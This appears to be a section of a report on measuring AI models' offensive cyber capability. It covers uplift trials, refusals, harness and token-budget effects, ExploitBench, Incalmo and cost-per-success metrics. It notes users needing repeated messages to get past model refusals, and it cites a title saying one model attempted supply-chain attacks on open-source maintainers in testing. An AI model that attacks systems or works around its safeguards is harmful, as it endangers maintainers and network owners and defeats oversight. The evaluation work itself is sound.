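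*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial with 20 matched pairs of people. One person in each pair, chosen at random, had Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no language model. Both spent eight hours testing a simulated company network. The mean score was 65.95 with the model and 26.75 without it. Of the 20 assisted people, 13 found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 others. The assisted participants used a coding agent, so the trial measured uplift from an agent, not from chat.

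The same agent working alone scored 76, above the assisted group's mean, but did not get into the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models together can go deeper than either alone. However, the agent ran only once, and 7 of the 20 assisted people also failed to get in, so an agent exactly as good as an assisted person would still fail a single run about 35% of the time.

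To separate these effects, a study needs to measure people without the model, people with it, and the model alone, all on the same tasks. The biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this and adds a group of experts for comparison. Logs are also important, because a captured flag alone does not show whether the model or the person steering it was responsible. For this reason, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, required competition teams to submit their conversations or agent records.

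### Prompt wording and refusals

The wording of the prompt affects all of these measurements. Examples like the five in *CyberCertBench* show a model the expected answer format, so a model that knows the material is less likely to lose marks over format. Instructions to plan or reason step by step can help with longer problems. Wan and colleagues did not try such instructions when they tested Llama 3 as an autonomous attacker, and they acknowledged that a user who put more work into the prompts might get better results.

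In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, people who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced. The experienced users also used prompting techniques far more often. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt wording, since the experienced users may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about security. An evaluator can measure that effect by writing several prompts before seeing the test tasks, running the same model with each, and reporting the spread of results.

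Wording can also affect whether a model answers at all. In the same competition, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their 2025 safeguards, which could be smaller than uplift from the same models without safeguards.

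If a model solves s of N tasks and refuses f of them, its success rate without refusals would lie somewhere between

s / N and (s + f) / N

For example, a model that solves 8 of 40 puzzles and refuses 10 scores 20%, but could have scored up to 45% if it had attempted them all. Leaving out the refused puzzles gives 8 of 30, or 27%. That figure assumes that the refused puzzles were about as hard for the model as the rest, which is doubtful because models are more likely to refuse the tasks that most resemble real attacks. Evaluators should report the number of refusals next to the score, and include in that number any replies that a filter cut off partway, as happened to Nova Premier.

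## How the harness changes the score

Several teams have measured how much the harness changes the score by running the same model in two or more harnesses. The effects range from about one percentage point to a twelvefold increase in tasks solved.

### Where one turn can go wrong

A run repeats the same five steps, often hundreds of times, and a mistake at any step can make the agent fail a task that the model could have solved.

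The harness first builds the context from the instructions, the task, the tool descriptions and some version of the history. If it keeps too little history, the agent can lose early clues, but if it keeps everything, old output leaves less room for new work. In *CyberGym-E2E*, a benchmark of flaws in real software, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) found that the OpenHands harness often loaded whole source files when only a small section was relevant. Its runs cost more and used up the context window sooner.

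Next, the harness calls the model and looks for a tool call in the reply. If the limit on reply length is too low, the reply may not contain one. When Zhang and colleagues ran *Cybench* in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty reply under their limit of 2,000 tokens, probably because it had used up the tokens on reasoning. They raised its limit to 32,768. Without that change, the token limit would have caused many of the model's failures.

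The harness then runs the tool, which has to work as the model expects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, found that two harnesses gave the agent a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its version of Node and the grader crashed, so those runs counted as failures.

The fourth step is to return the output, which may run to thousands of lines. The harness may cut the one line that matters if it trims the output, or fill the context window if it returns all of it. Shi and colleagues saw output fill the context window when they examined 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5.

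Finally, the harness controls whether an agent retries, continues or stops. Some agents in the same 200 runs gave up after a few failed ideas, although they could have carried on. A correct answer can also come too late to count. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer, but its 45 minutes ran out before the harness collected it.

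These losses add up over a long run. If each turn had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable harness fault, about 90% of ten-turn runs would avoid one, but only 37% of hundred-turn runs would. Agents recover from many faults, so the real loss is probably smaller, but harness effects should still tend to grow with task length.

### ExploitBench and its three arms

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) separates the model from the harness with unusual care. The benchmark, published in May 2026, has 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome and Edge. The agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. V8's usual defences stay on. The benchmark therefore measures how far an agent can get in turning a known bug into an attack, but not its ability to find the bug.

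Most benchmarks of this kind record only success or failure. ExploitBench has 16 flags in five tiers:

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the bug in the vulnerable version |
| 3 | 4 | It has some control over memory inside V8's sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
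| 1 | 2 | It controls what the program executes, up to running code of its own choice |

A program awards the flags without using a language model as a judge. For the upper three tiers, it sets new random challenges each time, so an agent can't earn a flag by printing an expected value or reusing an old address. An agent can submit work for grading any number of times and keeps any flag it has earned.

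Lee and Brumley limited each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of model thinking plus one tool call. They chose a turn limit because a limit on money or time would have penalised models with expensive or slow providers. They ran each bug three times in each arm and credited a flag if any of the three runs earned it.

The three arms differ in the software around the model:

- In the bare arm, every model gets the same prompt and the same six tools, with no hints and no management of its context.
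- The coaching arm adds automatic reminders. The runner sends one after 50 turns without a submission, one when three quarters of the turns have gone, and one if the model stops calling tools early.
- In the vendor arm, the vendor's own command-line agent replaces the common runner. Lee and Brumley ran this arm only for GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's Codex.

The bare arm is close to the minimal-agent baseline, except that its headline counts pool three attempts. These are the results for three of the nine models:

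| Model and arm | Bugs reaching tier 3 | Bugs reaching tier 2 | Bugs reaching the top flag | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bare | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Mythos Preview, bare | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bare | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

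GPT-5.5 earned the top flag, which requires running code of its choice, on only one bug and only in Codex. This is weak evidence that Codex made the difference, because each arm had only three runs and the model earned every other flag on the same bug in the bare arm. If its true chance of success were one in six per run in both arms, there would still be about a 24% chance that every bare run failed and at least one Codex run succeeded.

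Lee and Brumley conclude that the vendor's agent saves time and money without adding much capability. That fits the results at the top of the ladder but is less consistent with those in the middle, where Codex raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 bugs to 20. A benchmark that counted only complete successes would have shown a change from 0 to 1 and missed most of the harness effect.

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 reach tier 3 on nine more bugs, but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's count. Part of Gemini's drop may be due to failed calls to the model's servers, which ended roughly three times as many runs early. Coaching made little difference at this tier for most of the other models.

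The difference between models was much larger. Mythos Preview reached the top flag on 18 bugs in the bare arm, and GPT-5.5 came nowhere near that with any harness. The counts differ between sources, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave leaderboard figures of 21 bugs for Mythos Preview with coaching and two for GPT-5.5, compared with 16 and none in the paper's coaching arm. The number of pooled runs may explain some of the difference, since Lee and Brumley collected five runs per bug for Anthropic's models and used three of them in the paper.

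Newer models have overtaken all of these results. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% for the model, which was tested without its production safeguards. OpenAI gives 78.5% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, Astra's score pools the capabilities shown in five attempts per bug, so it isn't directly comparable with the paper's 18 of 41. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the original bugs in training (contamination), so it built a version with newer ones. Because Astra already scores 100% on the original benchmark, that benchmark can no longer show whether a better harness would help it.

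### Other comparisons on security tasks

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran two models on the 40 *Cybench* puzzles in four harnesses, and counted a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In the standard harness, which made the model write out its reflections and plans before each command, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solved 17.5% of the puzzles. Without the written reflections and plans, Claude solved 15% and GPT-4o 12.5%. A fuller terminal, which let the agent keep programs open between commands, raised Claude to 20% and lowered GPT-4o to 10%. With web search, which also changes the information available, Claude solved 20% and GPT-4o 15%.

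Zhang and colleagues suggest that richer tools give a model more options but can also confuse it. This is plausible, but each puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so no model moved by more than three puzzles between harnesses. Both models are long out of date, and the comparison is now useful mainly as an early sign that the same harness can help one model and hurt another.

CyberGym-E2E is a much larger test, with 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the full task the agent has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and patch the code without breaking the project's own tests. In the patch-only version it receives the triggering input at the start. Shi and colleagues allowed $10 and 90 minutes per run and first tested five combinations on 615 of the flaws:

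| Model | Harness | Patch only | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.4% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenHands | 68.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 22.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model tested in two harnesses, so it provides the only direct evidence of the harness's effect. Its success rate on the full task was about twice as high in Claude Code as in OpenHands. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Shi and colleagues attribute it to OpenHands reading whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant passages and kept a to-do list. Some of the harness effect therefore came from the budget, because OpenHands got less work done with the same $10.

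The other models each ran only in their own vendor's harness, so their scores don't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The same is true of a later round on all 920 flaws, in which GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 65.9% of the full tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed 37.9%. Much of that gap came from the cost limit, because Opus 4.6 is more expensive per token. When Shi and colleagues removed the limit for Opus 4.6, it completed 62.6%. All of these models are behind the frontier of late 2026.

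Shi and colleagues also changed the control flow. After a failed run, the harness started again with an empty context, a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. This raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 10.6% to 15.4%. They attribute the gain to the feedback and say that most tasks that failed once failed again without it, but they give no score for a second attempt without feedback.

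The largest harness effect comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025). The paper built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and tested whether an agent could reach at least one valuable target in each. In the best existing setup, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every command itself, using a prompt written with a security expert, and succeeded in 3 networks. With the paper's own system, also called Incalmo, the same model succeeded in 37.

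In Incalmo, the model picks a broad task, such as surveying part of the network, and specialised task agents carry it out with established security tools. Other software records what the system has learned and which machines it controls, so the model doesn't have to keep all of this in its context. Singer and colleagues chose this design after finding that existing systems spent effort on irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in detailed commands, lost access they had gained and filled their contexts with old output.

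The jump from 3 to 37 shows that Sonnet 4 could plan these attacks much better than it could execute them. But people had built much of the expertise for each step into Incalmo, so the jump doesn't show that the model already had all the necessary skill. The much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded in most of the networks inside Incalmo, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the design mattered more than the model's size.

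For a study of misuse, 37 is still the more relevant number, since the code is public and an attacker could use it too. But the same team built both Incalmo and the networks, so Incalmo might do less well on networks designed by others. Models have also improved a lot since Sonnet 4. Mythos Preview's success on AISI's 32-step company network suggests that the gap between planning and execution has narrowed.

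### Dividing the variation between model and harness

If an evaluator runs several models in several harnesses, the variation among the scores divides into three parts:

Var(score) = V(model) + V(harness) + V(interaction)

V(model) is the variance of the models' average scores, with each average taken over all harnesses. V(harness) is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, with each average taken over all models. V(interaction) is the remaining variance, which is large when a harness helps some models much more than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) recommends this calculation for comparing agents.

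Here is an invented example with two models, in percentages of tasks solved:

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 42 | 72 | 57 |
| Average | 46 | 66 | 56 |

The two models' averages are each 1 point from the overall average of 56, so V(model) is 1² = 1. The harness averages are each 10 points from it, so V(harness) is 10² = 100. If the two effects simply added up, Model A would score 56 − 1 − 10 = 45 in the plain harness. It scores 50. The other three scores also differ by 5 points from what adding the effects would predict, so V(interaction) is 5² = 25. The total is 126, of which the harness accounts for 79%, the interaction for 20% and the model for 1%.

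The choice of model matters despite the 1%. Model A leads by 8 points in the plain harness and Model B by 12 in the elaborate one, but averaging across the two harnesses nearly cancels these leads.

Evaluators can deal with this by using a locked-harness comparison, which runs every model in the same harness. It is cheap and gives a clear ranking, but the ranking holds only for that harness, and in the example the top model depends on the harness. They can also use a factorial comparison, which runs every model in every harness and reports all the scores. This shows any change of rank but can be very expensive. Running Mythos Preview three times on each of the 41 ExploitBench bugs cost about $25,000 in the bare arm alone.

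Nadgir and colleagues found a similar pattern on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to get the code of a scientific paper running and reproduce its results. In a harness called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.3%. In another harness, OpenCode, GPT-5.4 led by 84.6% to 82.1%. Opus 4.6's lead of almost 49 points had clearly disappeared, but this is weak evidence that the ranking reversed, because GPT-5.4 led by only one task and had a higher reasoning setting than in CORE-Agent. In a third harness, Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% at the same reasoning setting as in CORE-Agent, about 44 points more than it scored there.

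The logs help explain this. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex, where it mostly used the code's output. Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to abandon the original code and write their own. Across all harnesses, 95% of runs that repaired the original code succeeded, compared with 68% of runs that rewrote it. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, which suggests that it wasn't only due to agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

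A harness can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its score. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcome differed on 12 of them. A variance calculation based on total scores would show no difference between the two harnesses for that model.

### Two coding studies that disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in May 2026 that, on long tasks and among leading models of similar strength, the choice of harness often matters as much as the choice of model, or more. They cite a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of coding tasks in one harness and 34% in another. They also note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro in a common harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved to Claude Code.

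Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a model receives only the information its harness passes to it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines whether the model receives evidence of a mistake in time to correct it. One objection is that a capable model can use an error message to recover without special software. They reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. That is a fair observation about products, but vendors might add features for reasons other than necessity.

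Public leaderboards can't show how much the harness changes the score, because their harnesses differ in many ways at once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses of their own on 100 coding tasks, twice each. The simplest harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The most elaborate had all three and could also return to an earlier state when something went wrong. GLM-5.1 scored 13 points higher in the most elaborate harness than in the simplest, and the other two models each scored 8.5 points higher. Within any one harness, the models were at most 5 points apart.

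They also counted six changes of rank among nine possible comparisons. This count looks fragile because three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

Dan and colleagues found almost the opposite in October 2026. They ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in three existing harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, the harness 0.3% and their interaction 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task. Across the harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores differed by at most 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7, but Inkling scored 84.1% in one and 91.6% in another. The harness affected token use more than scores, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

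Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis. Dan and colleagues analysed single runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. Most of the variation between single runs comes from the difficulty of the task and from luck, which makes the shares for model and harness look tiny. Zhang, Xu and colleagues analysed average scores, from which most of that variation has already gone. Both studies published their average scores, so the same formula can be applied to each (in squared percentage points):

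| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 19.0 |
| Dan and colleagues | 14.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 18.4 |

On this common scale, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the first study and 9% in the second. The 9% is about thirty times the published 0.3% only because the unit has changed. But the two studies still differ on whether the model or the harness matters more, so the choice of unit can't fully explain why their results differ.

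The choice of models explains much of the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which made a small model component almost certain. In the other study, Inkling scored well below the other two models. Without Inkling, the total variance in that study falls from 18.4 to 0.6, and the interaction becomes the largest component.

The two studies also tested different kinds of harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built harnesses that ranged from deliberately basic to elaborate, while Dan and colleagues used three finished tools that people already work with. Dan and colleagues also gave the models a context of a million tokens and no limit on turns, so poor context management by a harness would have lowered scores less. Finally, their scores were mostly above 90%, which left little room for a better harness to help, while scores in the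 other study ran from 52% to 65.5%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that a factorial experiment could refute their claim by finding more variation between models of comparable strength than between harnesses. Whether the newer study refutes it depends on whether Inkling counts as comparable. They admit that they have no test of comparability that doesn't depend on a harness. This makes their claim hard to refute and less informative than it first appears, because any factor will seem important among models chosen for similar scores. But people often choose between models with similar scores, and for them the harness may matter more than the model.

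### What the split means for security tests

Both of these studies tested coding, so their percentages may not carry over to hacking tasks. Few security studies have run every model with every harness. *Cybench* did in 2024, with two models and four harnesses, and the formula gives 44% for the model, 24% for the harness and 32% for the interaction. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 points, so much of this could be noise.

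ExploitBench provides a larger grid, with nine models in both the bare and the coaching arm. The model accounts for 96% of the variance in the number of bugs on which each model reached tier 3, the interaction between model and coaching for nearly 4%, and coaching itself for less than 0.1%. The model's share is high partly because the nine ranged from small, cheap models to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's gain of nine bugs and Gemini's loss of eight almost cancel, which is part of why coaching's share is so low. An evaluator who saw only the 0.1% might decide that coaching was harmless, use it on Gemini, and badly underestimate that model.

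The harness share therefore depends on the particular models, harnesses and tasks in a study. It helps in judging how far to trust a ranking, but is less useful for judging how dangerous one model could be. Averages over harnesses give weak harnesses the same weight as strong ones, while a competent attacker would look for one that works. The best-harness rate, which is the success rate of the strongest harness tried, is more informative about how dangerous a model could be. In the invented example, it is 60% for Model A and 72% for Model B.

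The best-harness rate is biased too, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to have benefited from luck. In the five-harness study of alias2-mini, for example, either of the two harnesses that tied for first might well do worse in a second run. An evaluator can reduce this bias by choosing the best harness on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another.

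## Budgets and repeated attempts

A model can score higher simply because the evaluator allows it more tokens, turns or attempts. Any comparison of settings therefore has to control for the budget.

### Longer runs on the same tasks

Until late 2025, most agents stopped making progress early in hacking tasks, so raising the limit on tokens or turns mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

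About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The long runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on harder ones, and approached $100 on a few.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget B:

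success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds as many points as going from 2 million to 4 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens per run. The pattern must eventually end because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

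AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation. Across 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and, on the same trend, billions for a week's work. Larger token budgets therefore make progressively longer tasks feasible.

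The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 80% probability. At the frontier, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours in May 2026. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

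AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its regular tracking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit makes results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A low limit can be reasonable for tracking change even though it understates what a model can do.

### Context compaction

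A run of 50 million tokens is far longer than the models' context windows, some of which hold only 200,000, so the harness uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the session with a short summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup from AISI's tests outside cybersecurity, in which the model wrote a summary of the earlier turns when the context passed 130,000 tokens and continued from it.

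The 50-million-token budget includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and the model rereads its context on every turn. With 100,000 tokens in the context, 500 turns would use up the whole budget.

Compaction is a feature of the harness, and a poor summary can omit a clue the agent needs later. AISI took its lower-budget results from the same runs, with compaction available throughout, so switching compaction on can't explain the gain between 10 million and 50 million tokens. But the size of that gain depends on compaction, because the agent could not have used most of the extra budget if the harness had stopped when the context window was full. AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much the harness and the model each contributed.

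### The Last Ones

The budget matters even more on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain. The 59% appears to be a relative increase in steps completed, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million.

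| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, eighteen months of new models added about 8 steps. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget added about 6 steps. Comparing an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget would therefore overstate how much the models themselves had improved.

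In AISI's tests, no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, but would have completed it in none with a cap of 10 million tokens.

The average number of steps is a rough measure of progress because some steps take much more work than others. The best run in the seven-model study reached step 22, more than two thirds of the way by number of steps. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack, and it later raised the 14-hour estimate to 20.

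By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported an earlier count of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at this range, chance alone could produce a gap between them at least as large as 3 against 6 about a quarter of the time.

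The seven-model study found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models had levelled off by that budget, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get past a certain point in the attack, while the newer version of Mythos Preview was completing most of it. On AISI's separate hacking puzzles, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

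### Tasks where extra tokens help less

The evidence from software tasks is more mixed. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on METR's software tasks, using budgets of 8 million and 32 million tokens per run. The preliminary estimate barely changed, although under AISI's logarithmic pattern, doubling the budget twice should have produced a visible gain.

McFadyen and colleagues also found little benefit from the highest token limits. Raising the limit on SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on average. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. But these increases in the limit were small compared with the tenfold ones on the cyber range. For a tenfold increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two benchmarks.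 The software curves may have the same general shape as the cyber curves but flatten earlier.

Success rates on cyber tasks can also level off early as the token budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) reports that a much larger budget hardly raised one model's success rate on *Cybench*, even though the model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the puzzles it failed. A stuck agent will often keep working until something stops it, so hitting the limit doesn't necessarily mean that the limit was too low.

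AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. In hacking tasks, an agent can usually tell from the target whether a step has worked. But software tasks often allow such checks too, so AISI's suggestion doesn't fully explain METR's result.

### Several attempts instead of one

An evaluator can also spend a larger budget on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

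1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An evaluator doesn't know the true probability, only that c of n attempts succeeded. The usual estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, n = 10 and c = 3, which gives

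pass@3 = 1 − 35/120 ≈ 71%

Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 66%, but this formula underestimates pass@k on average. The estimate needs n to be well above k. With ten attempts, pass@10 can only be 0% or 100%.

Attempts at a single task are close to independent if each starts with an empty context and a clean copy of the target. The formula for independent attempts can be very inaccurate when p, the success rate, is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

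If it solved that last group half the time, its average would be 50%. Ten independent attempts per task would raise its score to only about 67%, because repetition doesn't help with the tasks it never solves, whereas a model with a 50% chance on every task would solve almost all of them. Similarly, a model that averages 5% might always solve 5% of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case ten attempts would leave its score at 5%. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and average the results.

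Against a real target, one attempt can change the next attempt's chance of success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* notes that a failed attempt can alert defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or permanently close that way in. It is more reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when an attacker tries many weakly defended systems and doesn't care which one they breach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed token budget for one long run with dividing it among ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, dividing the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, and the ten short runs did better only when the total budget was above about 23 million tokens.

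They didn't test this on cyber tasks, but splitting the token budget across several runs would clearly have lowered the success rate on The Last Ones. No model finished with less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would have produced no complete attack, while a single run of 100 million gave Mythos Preview roughly a 30% chance of completing it. An evaluator who compares one agent with several working in parallel also has to give both setups the same total token budget.

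### Cost per success

A low success rate can look reassuring even when attempts are cheap enough to repeat. Irregular therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The expected cost of a success equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's cryptography challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost about $224. On a harder challenge that involved moving between machines, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Successful runs on the harder challenge cost $7.15 on average, because they stopped at the goal while failed runs continued to the limit.

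As the budget per run rises, the cost per success tends to fall and then rise again. Suppose a model attempts a task in 100 runs. It would solve the task after spending $1 in 2 of the runs, $4 in 18 and $10 in 5, and would never solve it in the other 75.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $198 | $99 |
| $5 | 20 | $474 | $24 |
| $20 | 25 | $1,624 | $65 |

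With a $2 limit, the evaluator pays for many runs that stop just before they would have succeeded, while with a $20 limit most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The last five successes cost $230 each, which raises the average cost per success.

Real data show the rising part of this curve. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran several models three times on each of 39 *Cybench* puzzles and then worked out what would have happened with a lower spending limit. When the limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate went from 76% to 86%. The cost per successful run went from about $0.34 to $0.48. (The paper's own figures are three times as high, because it divides the cost of all three rounds by the average number of puzzles solved in one.)

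To avoid overspending, AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. This method works well for estimating what an attack would cost an efficient attacker, but not for finding the limit of a model's ability. In the example above, the evaluator would stop at $5 and miss a fifth of the successes.

If no run succeeds, the formula gives no answer, but the total spent still suggests a minimum cost per success. After n runs without a success, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n, so a success probably costs at least a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 on a large number of failed runs could put the cost above roughly $3,300, while one who stopped after $2 would have learned almost nothing about it.

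### Choosing a cap

Every test has to stop somewhere, and each kind of limit favours different models.

| Cap on | Tends to favour | Tends to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Models that do a lot of work in each turn | Models that work in many small steps |
| Tokens | Models that charge more per token | Cheap models that use many tokens |
| Money | Cheap models | Expensive models, even if they are stronger |
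| Clock time | Models on fast servers | Models on slow or busy servers |

In Kassianik and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per puzzle and DeepSeek v4 Flash about 145. Most models found nearly all their solutions within 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding more after 800, so a cap of 50 turns would have made it look much weaker.

Runs with the same token cap can differ greatly in cost, depending on the model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek V4-Pro made much less progress on The Last Ones.

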